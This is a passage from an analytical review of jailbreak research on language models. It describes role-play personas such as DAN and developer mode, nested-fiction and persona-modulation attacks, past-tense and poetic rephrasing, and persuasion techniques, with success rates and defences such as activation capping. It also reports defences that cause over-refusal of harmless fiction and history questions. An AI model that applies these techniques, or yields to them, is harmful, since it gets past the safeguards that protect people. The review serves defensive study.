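The last part is a labelled output format, such as a rule that each reply must open with the bookseller's name and a colon. The rule works much like prefix injection, though it looks like a request about layout. In a script, a character's name and a colon are followed by something that character would say. Some prompts ask for two labelled replies, one in the model's usual voice and one from the character, so that the model can refuse in the first and still comply in the second.

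DAN, the character who can "Do Anything Now", has all of these parts. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, identified the most typical version among a family of close variants. It repeatedly states that the character is free of OpenAI's rules, says the user will correct the model whenever it drops the act, and shows how to label the reply. It also sets up a game where the character starts with some points and loses several for each refusal. The points have no effect outside the text, but presumably they help because a character about to lose has a reason, within the story, to answer.

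Later prompts added more tricks. One large family claims that the user has switched on a developer mode, which exploits the model's tendency to defer to developers. These prompts also tell the model to ignore earlier instructions and to make up any answer it doesn't have, so some of the answers counted as successes are probably made up. Another family describes a fictional world or computer and places all the other tricks inside it.

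Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, measured how much each part of a role-play prompt contributes to harmful compliance. They wrote four prompts, with settings such as a military intelligence office and an academic study of threats, and divided each into a persona, a surrounding scenario and a closing block of task rules and output instructions. They then tested all eight combinations of these parts on four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. Adding the closing block to the scenario raised harmful compliance by 53.7 percentage points on average, and adding the scenario to the closing block raised it by 38.4 points. Adding the persona to both raised it by only 12.4 points.

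So the persona may matter less than the rest of the prompt. But it was the last part added in that comparison, when compliance had less room to rise, and a military analyst is a much tamer character than DAN.

### Prompts in the wild

Shen and colleagues collected 15,140 prompts shared between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites, and in two open datasets. They identified 1,405 of these as jailbreaks, mostly from the tags that users had given them. They then grouped the jailbreaks by wording, linking two prompts if their similarity score, based on the number of character edits needed to turn one into the other, was above 0.5. This produced 131 groups of prompts, which they call "communities".

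About 91% of the families had fewer than nine prompts, and these lasted 42 days on average. The 11 larger families lasted 208 days on average and spread across seven sources. The original DAN family ran from 8 January to 11 October 2023, and the developer-mode family from February to November. Shen and colleagues think people keep copying and varying the prompts that work, which seems likely. Most contributors were amateurs. Of the 803 accounts that posted a jailbreak, nearly 79% did so only once, while 28 kept posting them for more than 100 days.

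To measure success, they combined five prompts from each of the 11 larger families with 390 questions in 13 categories based on OpenAI's usage policy. They asked each question five times with each prompt. The table gives the ASR for some of the models, with separate rows for the illegal-activity questions.

| Model and questions | No jailbreak | Average prompt | Best prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
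| GPT-3.5, all questions | 0.410 | 0.685 | 0.998 |
| GPT-4, all questions | 0.442 | 0.685 | 0.999 |
| PaLM 2 (Google), all questions | 0.528 | 0.555 | 0.910 |
| GPT-3.5, illegal activity | 0.053 | 0.517 | 1.000 |
| GPT-4, illegal activity | 0.013 | 0.544 | 1.000 |

The overall averages both overstate and understate the jailbreaks' effectiveness because they include categories, such as legal opinions and political lobbying, that the models seldom refused. GPT-3.5 answered 97% of the lobbying questions when asked plainly but 90% with a jailbreak, because some of the prompts were so badly designed that they provoked refusals. The illegal-activity results are a better guide because the jailbreaks had refusals to overcome. In that category, the average shared prompt worked about half the time, and the best of the 55 worked every time.

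Shen and colleagues found five prompts that succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the oldest of which had been online for over 240 days. Jailbreak prompts averaged 555 tokens, about one and a half times the length of ordinary prompts, but the researchers found no significant relation between length and success.

When Shen and colleagues repeated the test on three dated versions of GPT-3.5, most of the prompts had stopped working by the last one. The average attack success rate was 0.685 on the March 2023 version and 0.671 on the June version, but 0.103 on the November version. The best prompt's rate fell from 0.998 to 0.477. The model had not become stricter in general, since questions asked without a jailbreak prompt succeeded at almost the same rate on all three versions. But when a question came with a prompt that no longer worked, the model refused to answer even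 if the question was what 1 + 1 is. Shen and colleagues inferred that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard that reacted to the prompts themselves. Lightly rewording the prompts restored part of their success rate.

Measurements from 2026 show that role-play still works on open models. Chowdhury and colleagues' four prompts cut refusal rates from between 41.0% and 99.4%, depending on the model and the set of requests, to between 0% and 10.4%. For three of the four models, that comparison also removed a standard system message, so role-play may not account for the whole drop. *Do Anything Now* tested prompts that people had shared as jailbreaks, whereas *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) tested how 15 user-shared role prompts changed a baseline attack success rate of 14%. Depending on the role, the rate fell by as much as 10 percentage points or rose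 by as much as 50. In a related test with seven models and three attacks, the same persona could have quite different effects on different models, so a role that weakens one model may not weaken another.

### Having a model write the persona

Shah, Feuillade-Montixi and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation*, estimate that a successful persona attack takes one to four hours to write by hand. Their method, persona modulation, uses a language model to automate most of the steps. The attacker chooses a category of harm and a question, then a character who would gladly give a harmful answer, and finally writes a prompt that gets the target model to play that character. Shah and colleagues wrote one prompt that made GPT-4 act as a research assistant, and it then took seconds to complete every step after the choice of category.

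The researchers tested 43 categories with one question each. For each question, GPT-4 invented five personas and wrote three prompts per persona. The researchers sampled three answers to each prompt, for a total of 45 answers per category and 1,935 per target model. A GPT-4 judge found harmful content in 42.5% of the answers from GPT-4, 61.0% from Claude 2 and 35.9% from Vicuna-33B, an open model. The judge missed about a third of the harmful answers in a hand-labelled sample, so the true rates were probably higher.

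Shah and colleagues also report that persona modulation made GPT-4 give harmful answers 185 times as often. This figure is fragile because the baseline of 0.23% is 2 answers out of 860. The questions were also very mild. The one for disinformation, "How might someone spread their perspective widely?", has a harmless answer, and a low baseline on such a question mostly shows that the model gave that answer. There may have been no refusal to overcome, in which case the result isn't a jailbreak in Wei and colleagues' sense.

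The results by category fit this reading. Across the three models, the rate was 96% for promoting xenophobia and 81% for promoting sexism, two categories where a character only has to voice an opinion, but 10% for spreading malware and 3% for encouraging theft. Persona modulation clearly changes what a model says when a question leaves the choice open, but these figures are weaker evidence that it extracts information the model would otherwise withhold.

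### Stories inside stories

Besides using a persona to change who is speaking, a jailbreak can present events as fictional. *DeepInception* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) extends this approach by nesting stories. Its prompt asks for a story whose characters make up their own stories, several layers deep, and work together on the restricted subject for a good cause. The model supplies the information as part of the plot, without the user asking for it directly.

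Li and colleagues had GPT-4 score how harmful the results were and reported the scores as percentages, which are not success rates. DeepInception scored 41.6% on GPT-4, 46.4% on GPT-4o and 42.8% on Llama 2. PAIR, in which one language model keeps rewriting a prompt, scored 20.0% on both GPT-4 and Llama 2. Many of the weakest results are exactly 20.0%, which suggests a five-point scale whose lowest mark counts as 20%. If so, 41.6% is an average mark of about two out of five. On a second set of requests, the same DeepInception prompt scored between 21.6% and 22.8% on five models, including GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 3, barely above the apparent minimum. Having another model ask follow-up questions raised the scores to between 30.9% and 69.9%.

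Li and colleagues draw on Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which 65% of participants were willing to give a stranger dangerous electric shocks because an experimenter told them to. They suggest that nested instructions similarly lead a model to follow orders without considering the result, but their experiments don't distinguish obedience from simpler causes.

Their mathematical version is more useful. Let *H* be the harmful content, *H′* the story around it, *X* the request and *X′* the added instructions. Then

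$$p(H, H' \mid X, X') = p(H' \mid X, X')\cdot p(H \mid H', X, X')$$

The success of a nested-fiction jailbreak depends on two probabilities. The first is the chance that the model writes the story, which is high if the request for fiction looks harmless. The second is the chance that the harmful content follows once the story is under way. The same argument applies to prefix injection, except that here the model writes a much longer opening before it reaches the restricted subject. Refusal training may also have included few examples of nested fiction, because such requests are unusual.

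To test the second factor, Li and colleagues took harmful texts from another model and measured how improbable they were under Llama 2 (their perplexity) in different contexts. The texts were more probable after one of Llama 2's own nested stories than after a plain request or a persuasive prompt. Nesting itself also seemed to matter, since harmfulness rose as the number of layers increased from one to five, and on Llama 2 combining a scene with several layers worked better than either alone. With too many layers, the model's output sometimes strayed from the original goal.

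A story can also make the answer less useful. Li and colleagues tried the method on OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons before answering, using the mild request about cutting down a stop sign. The characters drew up a detailed plan that was on topic but had little practical use, because it relied on a robotic arm with a nanotechnology-enhanced blade.

### A simulated character or a displaced assistant

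One explanation for role-play jailbreaks is that a language model simulates characters. Pretraining teaches it to predict what all kinds of people would say next, including people who would explain how to do something illegal. On this view, the helpful chatbot is also a character, one that later training taught the model to play. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) connects this view with earlier work by Murray Shanahan and colleagues. A persona prompt gives the model a different character to play, and the model predicts what that character would say instead.

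The other explanation is that refusal training mostly taught the assistant character to refuse, so anything that moves the model away from that character weakens refusals, whichever character replaces it. If simulating a character is what matters, a villain should be far more dangerous than a saint, whereas if displacing the assistant character is what matters, the two should be about equally dangerous, provided they are equally unlike the assistant.

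Lu and colleagues found a way to measure that distance in three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 roles, from editor to ghost, and answer 240 questions under five different instructions for each role. They recorded the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes for each token, and averaged them over the answers in which it really took on the role. This gave an average activation for each role and another for the model's default behaviour. The Assistant Axis is the difference between them:

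$$v = \bar h_{\text{default}} - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bar h_k$$

Here $\bar h_{\text{default}}$ is the average when the model behaves normally, $\bar h_k$ is the average for role *k*, and *K* is the number of roles the model fully adopted. A high position along *v* means the model is in a state like its usual one.

A direction built this way will always separate the default from the average role, so Lu and colleagues also checked whether it matched the main way the roles differed from one another. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts to roles such as reviewer and consultant, with the default assistant almost at the consultant end. This direction lined up well with the Assistant Axis.

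Pretrained models with no chat training described themselves as therapists or consultants more often when pushed along the axis. Chat training therefore seems to have built the assistant largely from helpful human characters the models had already learned in pretraining, which supports the simulation account.

To see how position affects safety, Lu and colleagues had each model play one of the roles and answer an unrelated question, then asked it something harmful. The second answer was harmful more often when the first was further from the assistant end, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52 across the models. Models close to the assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers. Displacement predicts this pattern, but these correlations leave about three-quarters or more of the variation unexplained. The character also mattered, as a demon gave more harmful answers than an angel that was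 about equally far from the assistant.

So both explanations seem partly right. Leaving the assistant role makes harm possible, and the new character influences whether it happens.

Displacement faded during one conversation. A persona prompt told Qwen to play an information broker who helps with insider trading, and its position started far from the assistant end. Questions about the character's past moved it further away, while practical questions, such as how a hobby trader should do research, moved it back. After enough practical questions, Qwen refused the next harmful request about half the time, although it had consistently answered the earlier ones and the persona prompt was still in the conversation.

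Playing a role doesn't always change a model's behavior much. *ANIMASK* (2026) compared the decisions of characters in simulated stories with those of the same models without the character descriptions. One character, Isolde Varne, puts her own supremacy above any moral restraint. At one point her description calls for forceful action, but she chooses caution, and the model makes the same choice without the description. Characters could describe themselves accurately in interviews and still make the same decisions as the default model. This may also help explain why Chowdhury and colleagues' personas added so little. Analysts and researchers are close to the assistant end of the axis, so playing one may hardly move the model, although nobody has measured those prompts on it.

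### Holding the model in place

If displacement causes harmful answers, preventing it should reduce them. Lu and colleagues tested this with 1,100 pairs of persona prompts and questions from a set by Shah and colleagues. Without intervention, the three models gave harmful answers to between 65.3% and 88.5% of the pairs, compared with 0.5–4.5% for the questions alone. Pushing the activations towards the assistant end lowered the rate significantly. The models mostly still engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer, and refusals rose only slightly. Pushing the activations the other way raised the rate a little, though it was already so high that it had little room to increase.

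A constant push also changes answers that were fine already. Lu and colleagues therefore developed activation capping, which steps in only when the model has moved too far:

$$h \leftarrow h - v\cdot\min\big(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\; 0\big)$$

Here *h* is the current activation, ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is its position along the axis when *v* has length one, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 5, then at position 7 the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. At position 3 the minimum is −2, so the formula adds 2*v* and raises the position to 5. Lu and colleagues set τ at roughly the average position of the model's normal answers and applied the cap in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

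Harmful answers to the persona prompts fell by nearly 60%, while performance held up on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence. The intervention changed only the models' position on the axis, so the drop is good evidence that displacement is part of the cause. The size of the effect is less certain, because Lu and colleagues chose the best of many settings using jailbreak and ability scores. A 60% reduction from the starting rates above would still leave about 26–35% of the answers harmful. The remaining harmful answers may come from the scenario and format, or from aspects of the assistant that a single direction doesn't capture. None of the three models was at the frontier or had reasoning switched on.

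### What refusing role-play would cost

It is hard to train models to refuse dubious role-play, or to filter it out, because it looks like ordinary role-play. When Shen and colleagues mapped their prompts by meaning, most of the jailbreaks were close to ordinary requests for games and stories in which ChatGPT plays a character. A filter based on subject matter would have a hard time separating them, and would block some legitimate requests from novelists and game designers.

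Some defences against fictional jailbreaks also make models refuse harmless requests. Li and colleagues tested a defence against DeepInception that adds demonstrations of refusal to the prompt. It cut GPT-4's harmfulness score from 41.6% to 21.2%, close to the minimum, but it also made the model refuse ordinary requests for stories. Chowdhury and colleagues edited models' activations to undo the effect of the fictional scenario. This reduced harmful compliance, but refusals of harmless requests rose by 33.5 percentage points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma.

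Activation capping looks gentler, since Qwen would still play the information broker and usually steered the conversation towards something legal. But none of the four ability tests involved writing fiction. Lu and colleagues also found that requests to write in a particular authorial voice were among the messages that moved models away from the assistant end, and capping limits that movement. A capped model might therefore write duller villains, which the published tests would not have detected.

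## Restating a request in another style, tense or purpose

A simpler kind of jailbreak restates the request itself, without adding a new speaker or setting as role-play and fiction do. A mild example is the question of what tools one needs to cut down a stop sign. A user could instead ask what tools people used for this in the 1990s, describe the job in a poem full of metaphors, or claim to be designing a signpost that vandals can't cut. The user is still seeking much the same information, but the wording doesn't much resemble the blunt requests from which models mostly learn to refuse.

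### Questions about the past

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, tested a change of tense. They took 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set, and had GPT-3.5 Turbo turn each command into a question about how people did the same thing in the past. They tried 20 rewordings per request and counted a success if GPT-4 judged at least one of the 20 replies unsafe. They repeated the test with the future tense. The table gives the percentage of requests that succeeded.

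| Model | Direct request | Past tense, 20 attempts | Future tense, 20 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 0 | 27 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0 | 53 | 5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0 | 74 | 25 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0 | 74 | 59 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 6 | 82 | 39 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1 | 83 | 42 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 88 | 61 |
| R2D2 | 23 | 98 | 94 |
| o1-mini | 3 | 84 | 45 |
| o1-preview | 2 | 78 | 56 |

R2D2's developers had trained it specifically to resist GCG's optimised strings. That training evidently did little against ordinary questions about history.

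These rates partly reflect the 20 attempts allowed per request. A single rewording worked on 57% of the requests to GPT-4o, which is a fairer comparison with the 1% for direct requests. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance, three attempts would have been enough for 92% of the requests. Yet 12% still failed after 20 attempts, so some requests must be much harder to reword successfully than others. Success rates were lower for harassment, disinformation and sexual content, probably because those requests contain more telltale words. The measured rate also depends on which model judges the responses. For GPT-4o, it was 88% with GPT-4 as the judge and 65% with Llama 3 70B.

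Changing the tense of a request can also change the task. If the request seeks general knowledge, such as which tools cut through a signpost, an account of what people used in the past contains the answer. But a request for a piece of writing, such as "Write a note excusing me from gym class", becomes a question about how pupils got out of gym class, which a model can answer well without writing a note. The o1 models sometimes responded this way, giving general advice on how to write an article instead of the article itself. Andriushchenko and Flammarion accept that many of these answers would be less useful to an attacker, even though the success rates measured by the judges were high.

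Andriushchenko and Flammarion attribute the past-tense weakness to mismatched generalisation, meaning that refusal training included few past-tense requests and did not carry over to them. Refusals learned in English often carry over to other languages. They suggest that a model represents the same idea similarly in different languages but has to represent different tenses differently, but they did not test this by examining any model's internals. *PAST2HARM* (2026), which extends the attack to multimodal systems, formally proposes that a model refuses a present-tense request at least as often as its past-tense equivalent. The proposition assumes that the safety data consists mostly of present-tense commands, which outsiders can't verify for most commercial models.

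The future-tense results complicate this explanation. Questions about what people will do are also unlike direct commands, yet they worked less well than past-tense questions on every model. Refusal data may contain more hypothetical requests than historical ones, or models may treat questions about history as more innocent. The o1 results give some support to the second reading. In successful attacks, the summary of o1's reasoning acknowledged that the request might be harmful, but the model often answered because the question was historical. Its refusal training had therefore generalised at least enough for it to recognise the possible harm. Its tendency to answer history questions seems to have outweighed that training, which is closer to competing objectives.

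### The price of refusing them

To see whether training could fix the problem, Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense rewordings of 50 requests, each paired with a one-line refusal. They mixed these with different amounts of ordinary conversation and tested each resulting model on the other 50 requests. They also measured how often each model refused 100 harmless requests on similar topics.

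| Refusals as a share of the training data | Past-tense success rate | Harmless requests refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No extra training | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

Each version trained on the same number of refusals, so the 2% version used about 19,700 examples in all and the 30% version about 1,300. The extra ordinary conversation in the 2% version kept the model from refusing too much. The 2% version looks like the best compromise. It was slightly harder to jailbreak than Llama 3 8B, which refused 19% of the harmless requests. But the harmless requests matched the harmful ones in topic but not in tense, so the table may understate how often these models would refuse a genuine question about history.

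The fix's success is weaker evidence for mismatched generalisation than it seems, because developers can train a model to refuse almost any recognisable format, whichever failure made the format work. Anthropic apparently did this with role-play. The experiment also did not test whether the new refusals extended to other kinds of rewording, and they may not have. *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026) studied prompts that break off and leave the model to complete them. It found that safety training on three kinds of incomplete prompt failed to protect the model against other kinds, and made it more vulnerable to most of them.

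### Requests in verse

Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues reported a similar weakness to poetry in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (November 2025). The team, based mainly at Sapienza University of Rome and the AI company DEXAI, wrote 20 poems in English and Italian. Each poem describes a short scene in metaphors and ends with one explicit instruction, without most of the plain vocabulary that would normally accompany it. Their harmless sample describes a baker's oven and then asks how to make a layered cake.

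The researchers sent each poem once to 25 models from nine providers, and 62% of the replies were unsafe. Three open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, judged the replies by majority vote, and people settled the unclear cases. All three judges were also among the models tested. Human annotators labelled 600 of the study's outputs and, according to the paper, agreed strongly with the judges.

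Bisconti and colleagues don't tabulate results for the same 20 requests in prose, so we can't tell from the 62% figure alone how much the verse contributed. In their second experiment, they had DeepSeek-R1 convert 1,200 harmful requests from AILuminate into verse, using five of their own poems as style examples, and tested both versions. The success rate was 8.1% for the prose and 43.1% for the verse.

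| Provider | Prose requests (%) | Same requests in verse (%) | Handwritten poems (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | 9.9 | 72.0 | 92 |
| Mistral AI | 21.9 | 70.7 | 87 |
| Google | 8.9 | 65.8 | 88 |
| Qwen | 6.3 | 62.2 | 80 |
| Moonshot AI | 6.1 | 52.2 | 75 |
| Meta | 8.3 | 46.5 | 70 |
| xAI | 11.9 | 35.0 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 1.8 | 8.7 | 26 |
| Anthropic | 2.1 | 5.2 | 30 |

The last column averages the rates for each provider's models. It isn't directly comparable with the other two because the 20 handwritten poems cover a different mix of subjects, including weapons and computer attacks. OpenAI's average combines rates of 50% and 65% for its two open-weight models with rates of 0–10% for the three GPT-5 models.

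The paper's abstract says that verse raised success rates by up to 18 times. That figure seems to come from one model, Qwen3 Max, which went from 2.9% to 55.4%. The overall increase was about fivefold. The word "universal" in the title is also too strong, since Claude Haiku 4.5 gave unsafe answers to 2.3% of the prose requests and only 0.6% of the poems.

When requests were converted to verse, a model's provider predicted the attack success rate better than its size did, which suggests that differences in safety training matter more. Bisconti and colleagues report that smaller models resisted better, and the rate was 1.5% for GPT-5 nano, 3.7% for GPT-5 mini and 6.1% for GPT-5. A small model may fail to work out what a metaphor refers to, much as GPT-3.5 Turbo failed to decode Base64. In other families, however, the smaller model was more vulnerable. The rate was 23.3% for gpt-oss-20b and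 8.9% for the larger gpt-oss-120b, and Qwen3 32B was more vulnerable than Qwen3 Max.

### What the verse contributes

A poem differs from a plain request in many ways, including rhyme, vocabulary and length. Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026), in *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, tried to separate the effects of these differences on one open model, Qwen3-14B. They took 30 pairs of poems and prose requests, removed poetic devices from the poems and added them to the prose. With the rhyme removed, the model refused 5 of the 30 poems that had previously succeeded. With rhyme added, it gave harmful answers to 7 of the 30 prose requests it had previously refused, but in all seven the rhyme had required replacing a word that tends to trigger refusals.

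Sorokoletova and colleagues then deliberately moved the harmful terms from the prose into the poems, which changed the outcomes. Exchanging fairly neutral words did not. No other device made a consistent difference by itself. They conclude that verse works because it combines many unusual features and loses the explicit vocabulary. This fits mismatched generalisation, since the model can interpret the poem but its refusals depend partly on words that the poem leaves out. It also suggests that rhyme and metre may matter less than the word "poetry" implies, and that a prose request full of euphemisms might work nearly as well.

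The poems may not always ask for the same thing as the prose requests. Bisconti and colleagues told DeepSeek-R1 to preserve each request faithfully and discarded the few poems that had drifted into another category of harm, but a poem can stay in the same category and still ask for more than the original did. When Sorokoletova and colleagues converted the AILuminate requests for their own study, they told the rewriting model to disguise the request and make the poem ask for practical guidance. Some of the originals may have asked for something less specific, so part of the rise on Qwen3-14B, from 10.4% to 46.9%, could come from a change in what was requested.

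A smaller set in the same paper contains 20 matched pairs of poems and prose requests, and the researchers labelled the answers by hand. Qwen3-14B answered 7 of the poems and 6 of the prose versions unsafely. Twenty pairs on one model are too few to rule out a real effect of verse, but the similar results make the lack of a prose baseline for the original 20 poems a more serious problem.

### Other literary forms and newer models

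*From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same group, combines an unusual style with an unusual task. The prompt contains a short cyberpunk story and asks for a literary analysis based on Vladimir Propp's work on the structure of Russian folktales. The restricted material is part of the plot, so a thorough analysis has to discuss it. The group attributes mismatched generalisation to the style and competing objectives to the analysis, which looks like a legitimate task that the model should complete. They think both mechanisms probably operate in the poems too.

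The tales had a 71.3% success rate across 26 models, and model size had no clear effect. This rate is hard to compare with that of the poems, because the paper's tables give the same overall figure for all 40 tales and for the ten that performed best. The tales also supply some of the restricted content, so a model that retells one could be marked as unsafe without giving the user much new information.

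Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, extended the approach to 31 models, including several from 2026. They rewrote AILuminate requests in five styles, among them bureaucratic jargon, theological debate and stream-of-consciousness memoir. The direct requests succeeded 3.8% of the time and the rewritten ones about 55%. Rewritten requests succeeded 9% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.6, 16% against Claude Opus 4.6, 30% against GPT-5.4 and 73% against Gemini 3.1 Pro. They succeeded 26% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model that had resisted poetry well.

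This shows that stylistic rewriting still worked on many models in early 2026, but it doesn't replicate the poetry result. The benchmark comes from the same lab, and none of its five styles is verse. Each prompt also adds a demanding interpretive task, so the results don't isolate the effect of style. The judges had to mark a response as unsafe whenever they were uncertain. The same rule applied to responses to the direct requests, but a long interpretation of an obscure text leaves more room for doubt than a short refusal does.

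### Reasons that a model cannot check

The third way to restate a request is to add a purpose, such as a university course, a safety test or professional work. The user can leave the request itself unchanged and only add a reason for granting it. Unlike verse or a change of tense, a stated purpose can make the request legitimate if it is true, as when a locksmith asks about locks for work.

*LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks what common gaslighting tactics are, in order to find out whether somebody is manipulating them. Gaslighting means making people doubt their own memory or judgement. Someone in a bad relationship could ask this honestly, but someone who wanted to manipulate a partner could type the same words, and the same list of tactics would help either person.

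The stated reason may still be evidence. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the user is honest after making a claim are

$$\frac{P(\text{honest}\mid\text{claim})}{P(\text{dishonest}\mid\text{claim})}=\frac{P(\text{honest})}{P(\text{dishonest})}\cdot\frac{P(\text{claim}\mid\text{honest})}{P(\text{claim}\mid\text{dishonest})}$$

As a made-up example, suppose that nine in ten people who ask about gaslighting are honest, that half of the honest ones explain why they're asking, and that only 5% of the dishonest ones invent a similar explanation. The explanation then raises the odds that a user is honest from 9:1 to 90:1. But if dishonest users learn that the explanation works and all start giving it, it lowers the odds to 4.5:1. A claim that anyone can easily make loses its value as evidence once people know that a model accepts it.

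For this reason, it often makes more sense to judge what an answer could be used for than to judge the person asking. *Blind Refusal* (2026), which studies requests for help in evading unjust rules, counts knowledge as dangerous if someone could take it from a helpful answer and use it to cause harm in a completely different setting. A short list of gaslighting tactics does little harm if misused, so a model can give it to everyone. Instructions for making a weapon are dangerous by this test, and a good reason for wanting them doesn't make them safer to write down. OpenAI's safe-completions follow similar logic.

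Requests are hardest to judge when their purpose determines whether they are acceptable. The Indian Express reported that researchers at the security company LayerX got Claude to attack a computer network by saying they were testing its defences. Companies do hire people to run such tests, which involve much the same steps as a real attack. Refusing all such requests would hinder criminals, but also companies trying to find their own weaknesses.

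It is less clear how much a stated purpose generally helps an attacker than how much a change of tense or style does. When Shida and colleagues added an expert role to their educational comparison on gpt-oss-20b, it succeeded in two of seven harm categories, up from one. *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests and What to Do* (2026) tested eight models on requests for help with research misconduct. Changing the stated goal from misleading people to improving the document lowered the refusal rate only from 44.2% to 41%, a difference that could easily be chance. Asking whether an action was acceptable, instead of asking the model to do it, had a much larger effect, raising refusals from 52% to 88%. The models apparently recognised more misconduct than they refused to help with.

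Giving a professional reason for a request can even make a model more likely to refuse. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) added unverifiable claims of legal authority to harmless prompts and found that four small open-weight models refused significantly more often. The paper suggests that these prompts were already close to what the models had learned to refuse, and that mentioning a legal setting was enough to trigger a refusal. The effect was much weaker in German than in French, which is hard to explain if the models were judging whether the user was credible. They may have been reacting to the vocabulary. Like rewriting a request as a poem, stating a purpose changes the words as well as the meaning, so some of its effect, whether it increases or reduces refusals, may have little to do with trust.

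Wei and colleagues' two failure modes do not fully describe the cases where purpose matters. A model with no conflicting goals and perfectly generalised refusal training would still have to guess whether the user was telling the truth about their purpose. Refusing whenever there is doubt denies help to honest users. In a survey reported in *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent*, 66.3% of respondents said that a model had refused a legitimate request, although the survey was small and relied on their own judgement of what was legitimate.

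People in similar positions often ask for more information. In *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of refusals in conversations about mental health, a clinician said that if a client asked where to find an illegal drug, she would ask what the client was seeking from it. One user also wanted the model to ask what people meant before refusing. Asking could help honest users whose first message was unclear. But a dishonest user can invent another answer, which the model can't check either. A company can check who its customers are before giving them access. In 2026, Anthropic limited the release of Claude Mythos, which was unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities, to a small number of organisations.

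## Persuasion and gradual escalation

Besides stating a purpose, people try to get requests granted by citing experts, giving compliments, pleading urgency or asking for a small favour first. Psychologists have studied for decades how well these tactics work on people. Several research groups have tried them on language models, in single messages and over whole conversations.

### Forty persuasion techniques

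*How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (Zeng, Lin and colleagues, 2024) presents a taxonomy of 40 persuasion techniques drawn from research in psychology, communication, sociology and marketing. It defines each technique and gives an example, such as a logical appeal that lists the diseases smoking causes and the benefits of quitting to persuade someone to stop. The techniques belong to broader strategies such as credibility (an expert's endorsement), relationships (compliments or shared values) and scarcity (time pressure). Zeng and colleagues class 31 techniques as ethical and nine, including threats and false promises, as unethical because they have negative effects on the person persuaded. Giarrusso and colleagues later condensed the 40 techniques into five groups.

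The researchers then trained a model to apply the techniques. GPT-4 often refused to rewrite harmful requests persuasively, but they found a prompt that made it do so for one request. GPT-4 wrote three versions of that request for each technique, 120 in all, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on these examples. The resulting "persuasive paraphraser" can rewrite any request using a given technique. For example, if a model refuses to reveal how a novel ends, a version using expert endorsement might mention a critic who recommends knowing the ending before reading.

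Zeng and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 broadly with 42 harmful requests in 14 categories. They used each persuasion technique to write 20 versions of each request, 33,600 prompts in total. A GPT-4 judge scored the answers from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a success. GPT-3.5 blocked the plain requests. Logical appeals and endorsements by authorities worked best, with success rates above 60% in some categories, while threats were generally less effective. The best technique depended on the subject. Logical appeals worked well for requests for unauthorised legal advice but less well for political campaigning, and negative emotional appeals did the opposite.

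A second test used 50 requests from AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and a paraphraser retrained on 230 prompts that had already worked. In each trial, the researchers tried the 40 techniques one at a time, each in a new conversation, until one succeeded. After three trials, the attack success rate was 68% for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, 86% for GPT-3.5, 88% for GPT-4 and zero for two Claude models. After ten trials, it was 92% for Llama 2, 94% for GPT-3.5 and 92% for GPT-4. An attack counted as successful if any of up to 120 prompts worked over three trials, or any of up to 400 over ten, so a single persuasive message must succeed much less often.

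Zeng and colleagues conclude that stronger models may be more vulnerable to persuasion, perhaps because they understand it better. They base this on GPT-4 being more susceptible than GPT-3.5 in the early trials. But the gap after three trials was one request out of 50, and after ten trials GPT-3.5 was more vulnerable by the same margin. The attacks failed on Claude, which suggests that a developer's safety training matters more than capability.

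Persuasive rewriting can also change what the user asks for. One of the paper's successful prompts, about homemade explosives, makes an emotional appeal but asks only for a high-level description. A model might answer that request more readily than one for instructions, whatever the tone. To measure the effect of persuasion, researchers need pairs of messages that ask for exactly the same thing.

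### Asking a model for an insult

In *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) tested whether persuasion made GPT-4o mini more likely to comply with two requests it often refuses, one for an insult ("Call me a jerk") and one for a way to make a regulated drug. They tested seven principles of influence from a book by the psychologist Robert Cialdini, who was part of the team. For each principle and request, they wrote a persuasive message and a control message meant to match it in length, tone and context. They ran 1,000 conversations with each message, 28,000 in total, and had a language model judge whether GPT-4o mini had complied. Compliance averaged 33.3% with the control messages and 72.0% with the persuasive ones.

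The table describes the messages that asked for an insult and gives the compliance rate for each.

| Principle | Control message | Persuasive message | Control | Persuasive |
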